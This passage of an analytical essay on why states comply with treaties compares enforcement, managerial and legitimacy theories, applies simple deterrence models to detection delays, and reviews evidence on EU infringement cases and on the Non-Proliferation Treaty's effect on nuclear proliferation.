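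Punishment in this model means losing the treaty's benefit for a while. A state that cheats loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, times one period's benefit if the punishment lasts two periods, and 19 times if it never ends. If the temptation to cheat exceeds the loss from endless punishment, threatening to end the treaty is not enough, and the parties need a larger penalty from outside it. The exact percentages depend on the utility function, so they aren't forecasts for any real tariff.

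This reasoning supports the depth objection to the managerial theory, which builds on the selection problem and holds that good compliance with shallow treaties may not carry over to deep ones. The objection also rests on evidence that prominent treaties are shallow. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, cut launchers but let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both had planned. Even the Montreal Protocol looks shallower on inspection, because most of the cuts in emissions came before governments had ratified it.

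Downs and colleagues also reinterpret one of the managerial theory's best cases, the rule requiring separate ballast tanks in oil tankers. In their reading, the rule worked because violations were expensive as well as easy to see. Port authorities could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and one day's detention cost the operator about 20,000 dollars, far more than a typical fine.

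The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, shows what can happen when violations carry little penalty. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. These navies knew what their ships weighed, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains the figures. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to those they knew of or suspected.

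Some deep treaties don't fit the theory well. The START agreement cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 percent and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That is reasonable, but it shows how easy it is to explain away an inconvenient case when judging a treaty's depth means guessing at an alternative history. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have led to more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they object that negotiators don't know how to produce such changes on purpose.

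Enforcement can matter even if states rarely punish one another, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Managerial writers take the rarity of punishment as a sign that enforcement is unimportant, but Downs calls the figures indeterminate for this reason and looks instead at what governments write into treaties. He and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five had language too vague to classify, and ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic law.

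They then scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement and for its depth. The correlation was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a strong association, as enforcement theorists would expect. But the team measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since signature, so a change that would have happened anyway counts as depth. The measure also depends on compliance. If penalties made states obey, the agreements with penalties would look deeper for that reason alone. The sample has so few enforced agreements that a handful of cases probably drives the result. And written provisions show what governments thought they needed, which may differ from what they did need. Downs calls the depth measure crude and the data a small first step. A proper test would compare deep treaties that differ only in whether they have penalties, and he doubts that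 enough of them exist.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing party in a trade dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper trade liberalisation in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it. Downs says the negotiating record strongly indicates that governments would not have reached an agreement without the stronger procedure.

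### When cheating goes unnoticed

The tariff model assumes that each country sees at once what the other has done. Dai observes that a breach may take time to harm other states and can be expensive to detect. Few people would notice a hidden laboratory, whereas an exporter notices an illegal tariff at the border.

A small extension of the repeated game, with illustrative numbers, shows how much delay matters. Suppose a cheat gains g per period, compared with complying, for L periods before anyone finds out. The gain then stops, and the cheat loses p per period for T periods of punishment. Discounted to the start, the gain adds up to g(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) and the loss to p·δ^L(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). The common divisor cancels, so the threat deters if

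g(1 − δ^L) ≤ p·δ^L(1 − δ^T).

Slow discovery helps a cheating state because it prolongs the gain and postpones the loss. Suppose the loss from each period of punishment equals the gain from each period of cheating (g = p), and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If discovery takes four periods, five periods of punishment are just too few to deter cheating, and six are enough. The punishment needed lengthens steeply as discovery takes longer.

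| Periods before discovery (L) | Periods of punishment needed (T) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 14 |
| 12 | 38 |
| 13 | 58 |
| 14 or more | No length is enough |

If discovery takes more than 13 periods, a cheating state has already gained more than it could lose from endless punishment. For a less patient government, with a δ of 0.90, the limit is 6 periods.

Inspections and penalties can partly replace each other. At a detection delay of 12 periods, halving the delay reduces the necessary punishment from 38 periods to 9, and doubling the penalty per period reduces it to 11. But without any penalty (p = 0), the condition holds only when L is also zero, meaning that inspectors detect the cheating before the cheat has gained anything. The managerial claim that openness deters even without sanctions therefore depends on inspectors being that fast, or on exposure itself hurting the cheat,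 which amounts to a penalty.

The model's assumptions that enforcers always find the cheat eventually and that discovery ends the gain both favor the enforcers. A state that has used the delay to finish a weapon may keep benefiting from it, and the penalty would then have to outweigh that advantage as well.

Real inspectors also raise false alarms. Under tit-for-tat, one mistaken accusation can start a spiral of retaliation between two states that were both complying. Downs recommends that states require stronger evidence before they punish, but punish more severely when they do. He notes that politicians find this hard, because opponents will accuse them of ignoring violations. Waiting for stronger evidence also delays punishment further, which is another reason to make the penalty heavier.

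### Who punishes, and who escapes

Punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, so each state would rather leave it to others. Downs accepts that the incentive to punish weakens as a treaty gains members, and that the problem is worst for public goods such as clean air, from which nobody can exclude a violator. He replies that states can link the treaty to something they can withhold, such as a loan or a trade agreement, or set up a tribunal to judge the breach and coordinate the response. Sometimes a single state has enough reason to act alone. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, without waiting for the organisation to act. But the United States was a large economy pursuing its own trade interests, and many treaties have no member with similar power and motive to enforce them.

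Sanctions also tend to fall on weak states rather than strong ones, which is why Chayes and Chayes doubt their legitimacy. Downs says that political economists, with few exceptions, avoid that issue. They treat unequal punishment as a fact of international politics, and their theory implies that a strong state with little to fear will comply less. Impartial procedures can reduce this inequality but not remove it, because a rich state can afford to accept a penalty and keep breaking the rule. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, describes how the European Union lost a WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef. It accepted that the complaining countries could retaliate in proportion to their losses, and kept the ban.

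A government that can lawfully withdraw from a treaty may not need to cheat. The other parties can stop performing their side of the bargain, but the departing state has broken no promise, so its reputation may suffer less. The right to leave also limits the penalties a treaty can impose, since a member would do better to leave than to pay a fine larger than the value of membership. Enforcement theorists can point out that economic sanctions and exclusion from other agreements may still apply after a state leaves. Downs counts both as enforcement even when no treaty provides for them. But a state that expects to be punished for building a weapon, in or out of the treaty, is responding more to the states that threaten sanctions than to the treaty.

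Harsh penalties may also keep states from joining. In Downs's set of fifty agreements, fourteen began with broad membership, soft duties and no coercion, in the hope that members would grow more ambitious as they deliberated. Seven began with a smaller group and much stronger enforcement. The typical small, strict agreement achieved significantly more, even after the researchers controlled for the number of members, and nearly a third of the broad ones seem to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements grew by an average of 308 percent. Seven agreements are little evidence for a general rule, and starting small is riskier when a single outsider can do serious harm while the others wait for it to join.

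Some governments prefer weak penalties because they expect to break the rule themselves one day. Downs explains the GATT's weak enforcement this way. The governments that drafted it thought that free trade would usually benefit them politically, but they knew that in a severe recession they might want to protect an industry. They couldn't say in advance exactly when, and they feared that others would abuse an open escape clause. So they chose penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. If Downs is right, better treaty design won't strengthen enforcement unless governments also want to give up the freedom to break the rules in an emergency.

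Many treaties need no punishment because they solve coordination problems. Once states have agreed on a procedure for bank transfers or emergencies at sea, a state that departs from it mainly inconveniences itself. Enforcement theorists agree and claim only that punishment matters where states gain by cheating. Downs does not estimate how many treaties fall into each group, so he and the managerial writers disagree less than they seem to. Most of their dispute is about how common and how important the treaties are that states can gain by violating.

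Outside coercion may also do damage. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite studies of contracts between individuals in which coercive sanctions seem to crowd out the parties' own ways of holding each other to a bargain, and explore whether too much third-party enforcement has a similar effect between states. The evidence from individuals may not carry over to governments, but if it does, adding penalties to a treaty that already works could make it less effective.

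### Help first, fines last: the European Union

Tallberg argues that the two theories describe successive steps of one process. The European Union (EU) has what he calls a management-enforcement ladder. On the lowest step, it gives members money, guidance and sometimes extra time to adapt. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then monitors governments, partly through complaints from citizens and firms. If it suspects a breach, it talks to the government informally before opening a case. A formal case begins with a letter, proceeds to a reasoned legal opinion, and can go to the European Court of Justice. The top step is daily fines for a government that ignores the court.

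Most cases end long before a fine. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal letters to the twelve states that were members before 1995. It followed up 38 percent of them with a reasoned opinion and referred 11 percent to the court. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed fines in 21 cases, ranging from 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day, but the court had to impose only one, over waste dumping in Crete. Not every case that ended early ended in compliance, because some were settled by compromise and the Commission may have dropped others because they were weak.

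The period before the fines is more informative. The court could already issue binding rulings, but if a government ignored one, the Commission could only start new proceedings, and the number of disregarded judgments kept growing. The backlog shrank only after a treaty reform introduced fines in 1993. One of the cases settled then was a fifteen-year-old complaint against France, which had ignored the judgment for eleven years. The Commission was also publicising violations more aggressively and encouraging more complaints in the 1990s, so the fines may not fully explain the change. Still, clear rulings and years of persuasion had not been enough on their own.

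Tallberg also finds both kinds of cause behind the breaches. EU rules on air pollution followed the German model, so Germany had little to change, while Spain faced heavy costs and its authorities refused to implement them. The depth argument therefore applies within a single set of rules, since the same rules can require more change from some states than from others. Finland's problem was capacity. The Åland Islands had their own legislative powers, which delayed Finnish compliance after Finland joined the EU in 1995. Once Finland found an arrangement to deal with this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

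Another study of EU violations, *Law and Order in the European Union*, covers 1978 to 2002 and concludes that neither theory can explain why some members break more rules than others. It attributes the differences to how independent governments are of their national parliaments. Tallberg discusses similar parliamentary delays in Italy and Sweden but classes them as incapacity, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the same problem.

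The EU's success depends on institutions that few other treaties have. Governments are reluctant to accuse one another because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. The Commission is less reluctant, and opened more than 800 cases a year on average, while WTO members, who have to bring their own complaints, started about thirty. Private citizens and companies can also enforce EU law in national courts and claim compensation from a government that breaks it, and governments find it very hard to defy their own judges. Tallberg thinks this combination is unlikely to arise elsewhere, because it grew out of decades of decisions by the court and the Commission, and most governments would not want to give up so much authority. Under the NPT, governments decide what to do about a breach.

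The violations also differ. A large majority of the EU's cases concern governments that wrote European rules into national law late or incorrectly. A parliament can fix this by passing the law, and the member gains little lasting advantage from the delay, so the Commission can escalate slowly. A state that is secretly building a weapon gains from every month that enforcement remains in its early stages.

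## The legitimacy theory: compliance as acceptance of the rule

Governments sometimes follow rules that nobody can enforce. Chayes and Chayes attributed this partly to a sense of duty, but had only circumstantial evidence for it. Enforcement theorists mostly leave duty out of their models. Legitimacy theorists make duty central, and argue that officials who accept a rule may follow it even when penalties are weak.

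"Legitimate" has two meanings here. A rule has normative legitimacy if it deserves obedience, and sociological legitimacy if the people subject to it believe that it does. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, also separates legal legitimacy, which is close to validity under a legal system's own procedures, from moral legitimacy. A rule can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. For example, a rich state might threaten to withhold aid until a poor neighbour signs a one-sided fishing treaty. The treaty is probably valid in law and may be morally indefensible, yet the neighbour's officials may eventually see it as fair.

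Only sociological legitimacy can explain behaviour, because a rule's moral merit affects conduct only if somebody recognises it. Writers often blur sociological and moral legitimacy. When an independent commission called NATO's military intervention in Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", it was giving its members' judgement, which is not evidence of what governments believed. Thomas reports that some eminent international lawyers distrust the word altogether. James Crawford finds it fuzzy, and Martti Koskenniemi thinks it gives an appearance of moral substance while avoiding any. Their complaints apply less to the sociological sense, since a statement about what officials believe is true or false, even if it is hard to check.

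### Three reasons to obey

Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule. People may fear punishment by someone stronger (coercion), calculate that obeying serves them better than disobeying (self-interest), or believe that the rule "ought to be obeyed" (legitimacy). Hurd thinks this belief comes from internalisation, in which an outside standard becomes part of how people see their own interests. He does not claim that a legitimate rule is good, or that people who accept one are docile, since someone with a strong conviction about what is legitimate may break a law that conflicts with it.

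All three reasons can lead to the same act, so Hurd looks at their other effects. Rulers who rely on coercion have to spend heavily on surveillance, and obedience drops when they aren't watching. People who obey out of self-interest keep recalculating whether it benefits them and will leave as soon as they find a better option. People who accept a rule as legitimate follow it by habit, and breaking it takes deliberation and makes them uncomfortable.

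Hurd argues that a state that has internalised a rule has also changed its view of its interests, so it sees no conflict between them. Hurd therefore calls it incoherent to look for legitimacy in cases where a state obeyed a rule against its own interests. That removes the most obvious test of the theory, but a researcher could still compare what a government wanted before and after it accepted the rule, or compare that government with a similar one that never accepted it.

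Hurd considers five ways of detecting legitimacy and concedes that none would be conclusive. The first is to measure the rate of compliance, but a high rate could result from coercion, self-interest or legitimacy. The second is to read leaders' explanations of why they complied, but leaders may want to look virtuous or hard-headed. The third is to examine their excuses for breaking a rule, which suggest that they feel a need to justify themselves but may be lip service. The fourth is to see whether other powerful bodies rush to defend a threatened institution, as an army does when it declares its loyalty to the constitution in a crisis, but they may be protecting themselves. The fifth is to try to show that coercion and self-interest cannot account for what happened. Hurd still thinks the Chayeses gave up too early when they denied that anyone could rigorously establish whether states keep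 treaties only out of interest. He also objects to scholars who assume coercion until somebody proves legitimacy.

### Borders, and a promise from Japan

Hurd's own evidence comes from ruling out fear and self-interest as explanations for why states follow the rule of respecting one another's borders. If only fear of a military response protected borders, weak states would often disappear. Canada could not stop an American invasion, however much it spent on defence, and many other borders are undefended or indefensible. Yet by Hurd's count, conquest had eliminated only one recognised state since 1945, South Vietnam. If self-interest protected borders, foreign ministries would constantly work out whether an invasion would serve their country's interests. Hurd says that they almost never do this, in strong states or weak ones, and concludes that most governments have internalised the rule.

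Hurd's argument against coercion is persuasive, but his argument against self-interest is weaker because he supports it with general works on foreign policy, not ministry records. The absence of calculation also fits the Chayeses' simpler account, in which governments have too few analysts to reopen every question. The US government doesn't need a new study each year to know that occupying Canada would be ruinous. Thomas lists habit as a separate explanation that anyone claiming legitimacy has to rule out, and a habit may have begun as a calculation that nobody saw reason to repeat.

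Hurd's second case is Japan's response in 1994, when the Security Council was considering sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear program. Koreans living in Japan were sending home between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year, in a North Korean economy of about $20 billion, and the sanctions would have had to stop these payments. The Japanese government opposed strong sanctions and worked to delay or weaken them, but it announced in advance that it would abide by whatever the Council decided. Hurd takes this as a strong sign that Japan accepted the Council's authority. He admits that Japan may also have wanted to improve its chances of a permanent seat on the Council, but replies that the promise could only have helped if other governments thought a good member should obey the Council. Japan never had to keep the promise, because the United States and North Korea reached the Agreed Framework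 that October.

Hurd later developed the theory in a book, *After Anarchy*, and its cases have the same problem. Wong praises the theory in a review but thinks Hurd often asserts the evidence more than he demonstrates it. Hurd attributes the end of UN sanctions on Libya to Libya's success in arguing that they were illegitimate, but sanctions also tend to weaken over time. Small states supported the new United Nations in 1945, perhaps because they found the Allies' plan legitimate, or because they wanted some international body after a world war and this was the one available.

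### What gives a rule its pull

Hurd leaves open why governments accept some rules and not others. The international lawyer Thomas Franck proposed an answer in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990) and restated it in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995). He argues that people see a rule as legitimate when they believe that its makers and enforcers followed what he calls "right process". Four properties of a rule strengthen this belief, and with it the rule's pull toward compliance: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence. The NPT does well on some of these and badly on others.

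**Determinacy** is the clarity of a rule's message. A 1958 convention extended a coastal state's continental shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could exploit the seabed, so the limit moved with technology. A 1982 convention replaced this with distances and depths that a surveyor can measure. Franck argues that clear rules are harder to evade because an evasive reading becomes laughable. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to decide which disputes were "domestic" and so outside the court's jurisdiction. Its lawyers could have ended the case by using this right, but they chose weaker arguments and lost. Franck credits the clarity of the word "domestic". But the US government then refused to comply with the judgment, so the word's clarity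 seems to have affected its legal arguments more than its policy.

The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons scores high on determinacy. It is less clear about the steps that lead to a bomb, because the treaty does not define "manufacture". The disarmament promise scores low because it has no deadline, so a nuclear-weapon state can always say it is still trying.

**Symbolic validation** means the rituals, emblems and pedigree that mark a rule as part of the social order. UN peacekeepers are too few and too lightly armed to stop a determined army, but armies often defer to their blue helmets. Old rules also command respect. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran argued that the embassy had helped the Shah's secret police. According to Franck, neither the International Court nor the Security Council would weigh this against the ancient immunity of diplomats.

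On this property the NPT scores fairly high. It is more than half a century old, nearly every state belongs to it, and its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. They also review it at a conference every five years. Such ceremonies can show disagreement as well as authority, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document.

**Coherence** requires that a rule treat like cases alike, and that any exception rest on a principle in general use. Franck imagines a plan to forgive the debts of poor countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. Everyone would reject it, since the alphabet has nothing to do with debt. He considers one exception in world trade rules coherent. Members must normally offer all trading partners the same terms, but rich countries may temporarily give better terms to the poorest. The exception departs from the rule's wording but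 serves its purpose of increasing trade for everyone.

The NPT's exception is harder to defend. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The date is less arbitrary than the alphabet, because a cut-off keeps the number of nuclear states from growing, which is the treaty's purpose. But the trade exception favours the weakest members for a time, while the nuclear exception favours some of the strongest and has no end date. Its best defence is that it will end with disarmament. But the disarmament promise is the treaty's least determinate, which weakens the coherence of the whole treaty. Uneven application, such as the inconsistent reporting of violations that Goldschmidt criticised, weakens it further.

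**Adherence** is a rule's connection to the higher rules about how states make law. Franck names some of the basic ones: states are equal, only their consent can restrict their sovereignty, and consent binds them. States also have duties they didn't individually choose, because they belong to the community of states. For instance, they treat their treaties as binding even if they never ratified the convention that contains this rule.

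The NPT scores high here because its members consented to it through the usual procedure and it has rules for leaving. The inequality between members does not lower the score, because equal states may sign away some of their rights. The weak point is the Security Council veto, which lets a nuclear-weapon state block the response to its own breach.

Franck gives no weights, so the four scores don't add up to a total. They loosely fit the record, since states have kept the clear ban better than the vague promise to disarm. But enforcement theorists would expect the same, because the states that promised to disarm are among those with the least to fear from punishment. Anyone scoring the treaty today also knows how it turned out, which could bias the scores. A fairer test would be to score a set of new treaties on the day they are signed and compare their records years later.

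Franck's 1995 book treats legitimacy as one part of fairness and distributive justice, meaning who gets what, as the other. Legitimacy tends to favour order and justice tends to favour change, so the two can conflict, as they did over the embassy in Tehran. Lawmakers who try to serve both may write less clear rules. Promising "fair compensation" for seized property, rather than a named sum, invites argument about what the owner deserves. Franck's distinction helps explain why many governments both accept and resent the NPT. They may think that the treaty came about properly and still consider its division of rights unjust. Evidence is needed to show whether that sense of injustice changes what states do.

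### Obligation through law and practice

A rule with all four properties still has to reach the officials who carry it out. The law professor Harold Koh described one route in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). Someone provokes a dispute over a rule, for example with a lawsuit or a diplomatic protest. The dispute leads to an interpretation of the rule, which then enters the state's statutes, court rulings and administrative routines. Officials who follow domestic law then also follow the international rule.

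One of Koh's examples is the ABM Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of it that would have allowed tests of space-based missile defences. Senators and former officials disputed this reading, Congress withheld money for tests that the older reading ruled out, and the Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. Many of those who defended the treaty also disliked the missile programme, so they may have invoked the law mainly because it helped them oppose the programme. Koh's process also works best where courts and legislatures can defy the executive, so it explains less about North Korea.

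Brunnée and Toope (2011) argue in *Interactional international law* that legal obligation is a commitment that people build and maintain together. It requires some shared understanding of what a rule is for. The rule must also largely meet eight standards from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller: it should be general, public, forward-looking, clear, free of contradiction, possible to follow and reasonably constant, and officials should follow it in practice. Those involved must also keep applying the rule in a way that respects these standards. A treaty text alone does not secure this commitment. Brunnée and Toope (2018) write in *International Law and the Practice of Legality* that concluding a treaty is often just the start of a long process of building law.

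At a 2005 summit, UN members endorsed a "responsibility to protect" people from atrocities. The idea had wide support, but the Security Council was to decide case by case whether to intervene, subject to the veto, and states had not acted on it consistently. Brunnée and Toope therefore deny that it had become law. They also discuss the climate regime, which by their account had lasted more than twenty years although its participants often wanted incompatible things. They shared a technical vocabulary, a working knowledge of the science and a set of procedures, which was enough to keep them working within the same legal framework.

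A rationalist can accept all of this and still explain it by interest, because clear and stable rules make other states usefully predictable. Brunnée and Toope answer that people who reason with shared standards come to feel committed to them. They cite the ban on torture, which they say kept its force despite concerted attempts to undermine it after 11 September 2001. But they also use the ban to illustrate how fragile shared understandings are. If the theory is consistent with both the survival and the erosion of a norm, the torture ban does little to confirm it.

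The legitimacy theory predicts that when nuclear-weapon states neglect disarmament, other members become less committed to the NPT, even if the penalties for building a bomb stay the same. This follows from its premise that obligation depends on officials acting in line with the rules.

### Taxpayers, Chicagoans and states

Legitimacy and enforcement can also support each other. The political scientist Margaret Levi showed how in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from the Roman Republic to modern Australia. No ruler can afford to force every taxpayer to pay. Many pay willingly if they think the ruler will keep the bargain and others will pay too. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. It is voluntary because taxpayers choose to pay, and only "quasi" because the state punishes those it catches evading.

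An example with illustrative numbers shows why the punishment matters even to honest taxpayers. Suppose that 80 of 100 taxpayers will pay as long as they expect at least 90 people to pay, and that the other 20 pay only under compulsion. Without enforcement, at most 80 people would pay, which is fewer than 90, so the willing taxpayers stop too and the tax office collects nothing. If the office can compel 10 of the unwilling, the total reaches 90 and the other 80 pay voluntarily. Now suppose that the tax comes to look unfair and the number of unwilling taxpayers rises to 40. The office then has to compel 30 people, three times as many as before, to reach 90.

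Inspections may have a similar effect under the NPT. A government that would otherwise not want a bomb may want one if it suspects that a rival is building one. Inspections deter governments that are unwilling to comply, and they also reassure willing ones when inspectors find no weapons program in a rival state. Punishment reassures willing governments only if it looks even-handed, but sanctions tend to fall on weak states.

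Levi's taxpayers keep checking what others do and stop paying if too many people cheat, whereas Hurd's believers, having fully internalised the duty to pay, would carry on at least for a while. Hurd objects that Levi treats interests as fixed and moral conduct as separate from rational choice. Those assumptions make Levi's account easier to test, because it specifies what should make compliance collapse.

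The best-known evidence that legitimacy affects behaviour comes from studies of individuals. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported a telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked how often they sped, parked illegally, littered, disturbed the neighbours, drove drunk and shoplifted. He also asked how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether their friends would disapprove, whether they thought these acts were wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the law and supported the police and courts.

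Tyler found that people who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after he controlled for other factors. Legitimacy was more strongly associated with obedience than the perceived risk of getting caught was, but less strongly than the belief that an act was wrong. In a passage that Franck quotes, Tyler distinguishes obeying a law because it seems just from obeying it because the authority behind it has the right to decide. He also found that people judged the police and courts more by whether their procedures were fair than by whether the result was favourable.

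Tyler's respondents reported their own offences, and some may have hidden them. People who break the law may also think less of the police as a result. The second round of interviews helps with this problem because it let Tyler compare earlier attitudes with later behaviour, but some lasting trait could still affect both.

Tyler's study has limited relevance to states, although Franck calls it "poignantly relevant" to the community of nations. Chicagoans grew up under laws that they mostly had no part in making and cannot easily leave, whereas states negotiate their treaties and can withdraw from many of them. Leaders also act on behalf of their citizens, and may feel a stronger duty to protect them than to keep a promise to foreigners. Above all, Tyler's results describe averages, which offer little reassurance when a single serious breach could undo a treaty.

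Tyler's findings seem to apply best to people inside governments. A customs officer who checks export licences or a scientist who accounts for uranium is also an individual subject to the law, often with little chance of being caught breaking it. If Tyler is right, such people are more likely to follow nuclear regulations when they think the regulator is fair.

### Three objections

Critics often suspect the legitimacy theory of circularity. A researcher who infers that a rule is legitimate because states obey it cannot then use its legitimacy to explain their obedience. Tyler avoided this problem by measuring legitimacy separately, asking people about their beliefs. Franck's properties partly avoid it for treaties, because anyone can judge a text's clarity before looking at the compliance record. But these properties are supposed causes of belief in a rule's legitimacy, not measures of it,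 and everybody can hate a clear rule. The objection applies more strongly to Brunnée and Toope, who hold that obligation exists only while states practise it. On their account, it is hard to tell whether a state that violates a rule broke an obligation or the obligation had already lapsed.

Another objection is that states cannot believe anything. Hurd acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where he assumes that a state can "feel" the pull of a rule and calls the assumption contentious. Enforcement theorists simplify in a similar way when they give a state a single set of preferences and a discount factor. Because beliefs and preferences really belong to people, the legitimacy theory needs to specify whose acceptance matters. In a democracy, it may be the acceptance of judges, legislators and voters, and Koh's account explains how their views reach policy. In a dictatorship, it may be the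 acceptance of a few men, and a new leader may not accept the rule.

The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that governments acting from interest have good reason to talk about principle. A state with no desire for nuclear weapons can present its restraint as loyalty to the law, and one that wants fewer inspections can complain of double standards. One reply is that a pretext would be useless if nobody took the principle seriously. The case of Japan suggests that a government earns credit for obeying the Security Council only if others think it should obey. This shows that legitimacy matters to some of the audience, but the government itself may still care only about the credit. Private records are better evidence of motive than speeches, though Hurd notes that even decision-makers may not know their own motives.

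### What would count as evidence

Good evidence for legitimacy would come from cases where it and fear of losses should lead to different behaviour.

| Situation | If fear of losses explains compliance | If acceptance explains compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections become rarer, and the gain from cheating stays the same | Cheating increases | Little changes |
| Leading states break their side of the bargain, and penalties for others stay the same | Little changes, unless the treaty is now worth less to the others | Compliance weakens |
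| An agency adopts fairer procedures without stronger penalties | Little changes | Compliance improves |
| A government could cheat cheaply, usefully and in secret | It cheats | It holds back |

The strongest evidence for the legitimacy theory would be a state that complied even though it could gain from cheating and could cheat easily without being observed. Restraint by a state with no enemies and no interest in a bomb would not support the theory. The government's internal papers would also have to show that officials rejected cheating because the state had promised not to, or that they never raised it despite an obvious motive. A memo rejecting the plan as too expensive would be evidence for self-interest.

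This test is difficult to run because secret cheating becomes known only if someone exposes it. South Korea's laser experiments are a small example of such cheating. Acceptance of the rule did not stop the scientists who ran them, whatever the government believed. Restraint is harder to find, because a government that never considers a bomb programme leaves no plans for inspectors or historians to discover.

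## Do the treaty and the threat of sanctions keep states from seeking nuclear weapons?

Because restraint leaves few records, political scientists have looked for it in statistics. Some have compared NPT members with non-members, and others have compared states that depend on the United States with states that do not. Both comparisons suggest large effects, but both face the selection problem, because a government that wants a bomb has reason to stay out of the treaty and may also avoid depending on the United States.

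### The estimated effect of membership

The most careful estimate of the treaty's effect comes from Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. Like von Stein, they worried that a hidden preference might explain both joining and complying. They tried to estimate that preference from each state's record with other treaties, since a government that readily joins those was probably already willing to ratify the NPT.

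Fuhrmann and Lupu used this measure, along with other characteristics, to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT in each year. They then paired members with similar non-members, much as Simmons and Hopkins had done with the IMF data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarized the results in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If the whole difference is due to the treaty, membership cuts the risk by more than four-fifths.

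A companion essay, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, sets out two mechanisms that Fuhrmann and Lupu propose to explain how a treaty without penalties could have such an effect. The first is information, since inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and planning, which makes cheating riskier. The second is domestic politics. A company that runs nuclear power stations may press the government to comply, because it could lose business if a breach disrupted the civilian programme. The information mechanism has more evidence behind it, because inspectors have exposed real violations, whereas in most countries few private companies have much at stake in the NPT.

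Other researchers have not always found an effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu list 13 quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings differ partly because governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree over which states had one and when it began or ended. So few states have built a bomb that reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a study's conclusion.

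Several kinds of government join the treaty, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart even with better data. CSIS describes three. The first never wanted a bomb and gives up nothing by joining. The second did want one but joins reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and inspections and the fear of punishment then stand in its way. The third joins sincerely, but its successors regret it and can't expel the inspectors without revealing what they intend. The treaty constrains the second and third but not the first, and all three have good reason to pose as the first.

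To settle whether the treaty keeps states from seeking nuclear weapons, a researcher would need to assign treaty membership at random or replay history without the treaty. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call questions that no experiment could answer "fundamentally unidentified", and CSIS suggests that the NPT's effect may be one of them. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching helps, but it cannot rule out unmeasured differences between members and non-members.

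An example with invented numbers shows how large an unmeasured difference between members and outsiders would have to be to explain the treaty's apparent effect. Suppose that governments that secretly want a bomb have a 10 percent chance of pursuing one in any year, whether or not they belong to the treaty, and that other governments never do. If 66.5 percent of outsiders and 11.4 percent of members wanted a bomb, the yearly figures would be 6.65 percent for outsiders and 1.14 percent for members, even though the treaty had no effect. That is a very large difference between countries that are similar on the measured factors. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also indicate that an omitted factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

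The comparison could also be biased the other way and understate how much the treaty restrains its members. Some governments may join to obtain nuclear technology for a future weapon, in which case the members include more would-be cheats than they appear to. Membership seems to lower the risk, but the four-fifths figure is much less certain than its decimal places make it look.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

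The treaty has no penalties of its own, so an enforcement theorist would ask who supplies them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks it has mainly been the United States. His article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) uses data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He expanded the argument in a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues debated with him in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019).

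Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that the record of sanctions looks poor at first. US sanctions on weapons programmes that had already started succeeded in three of 22 cases, about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea since 2002.

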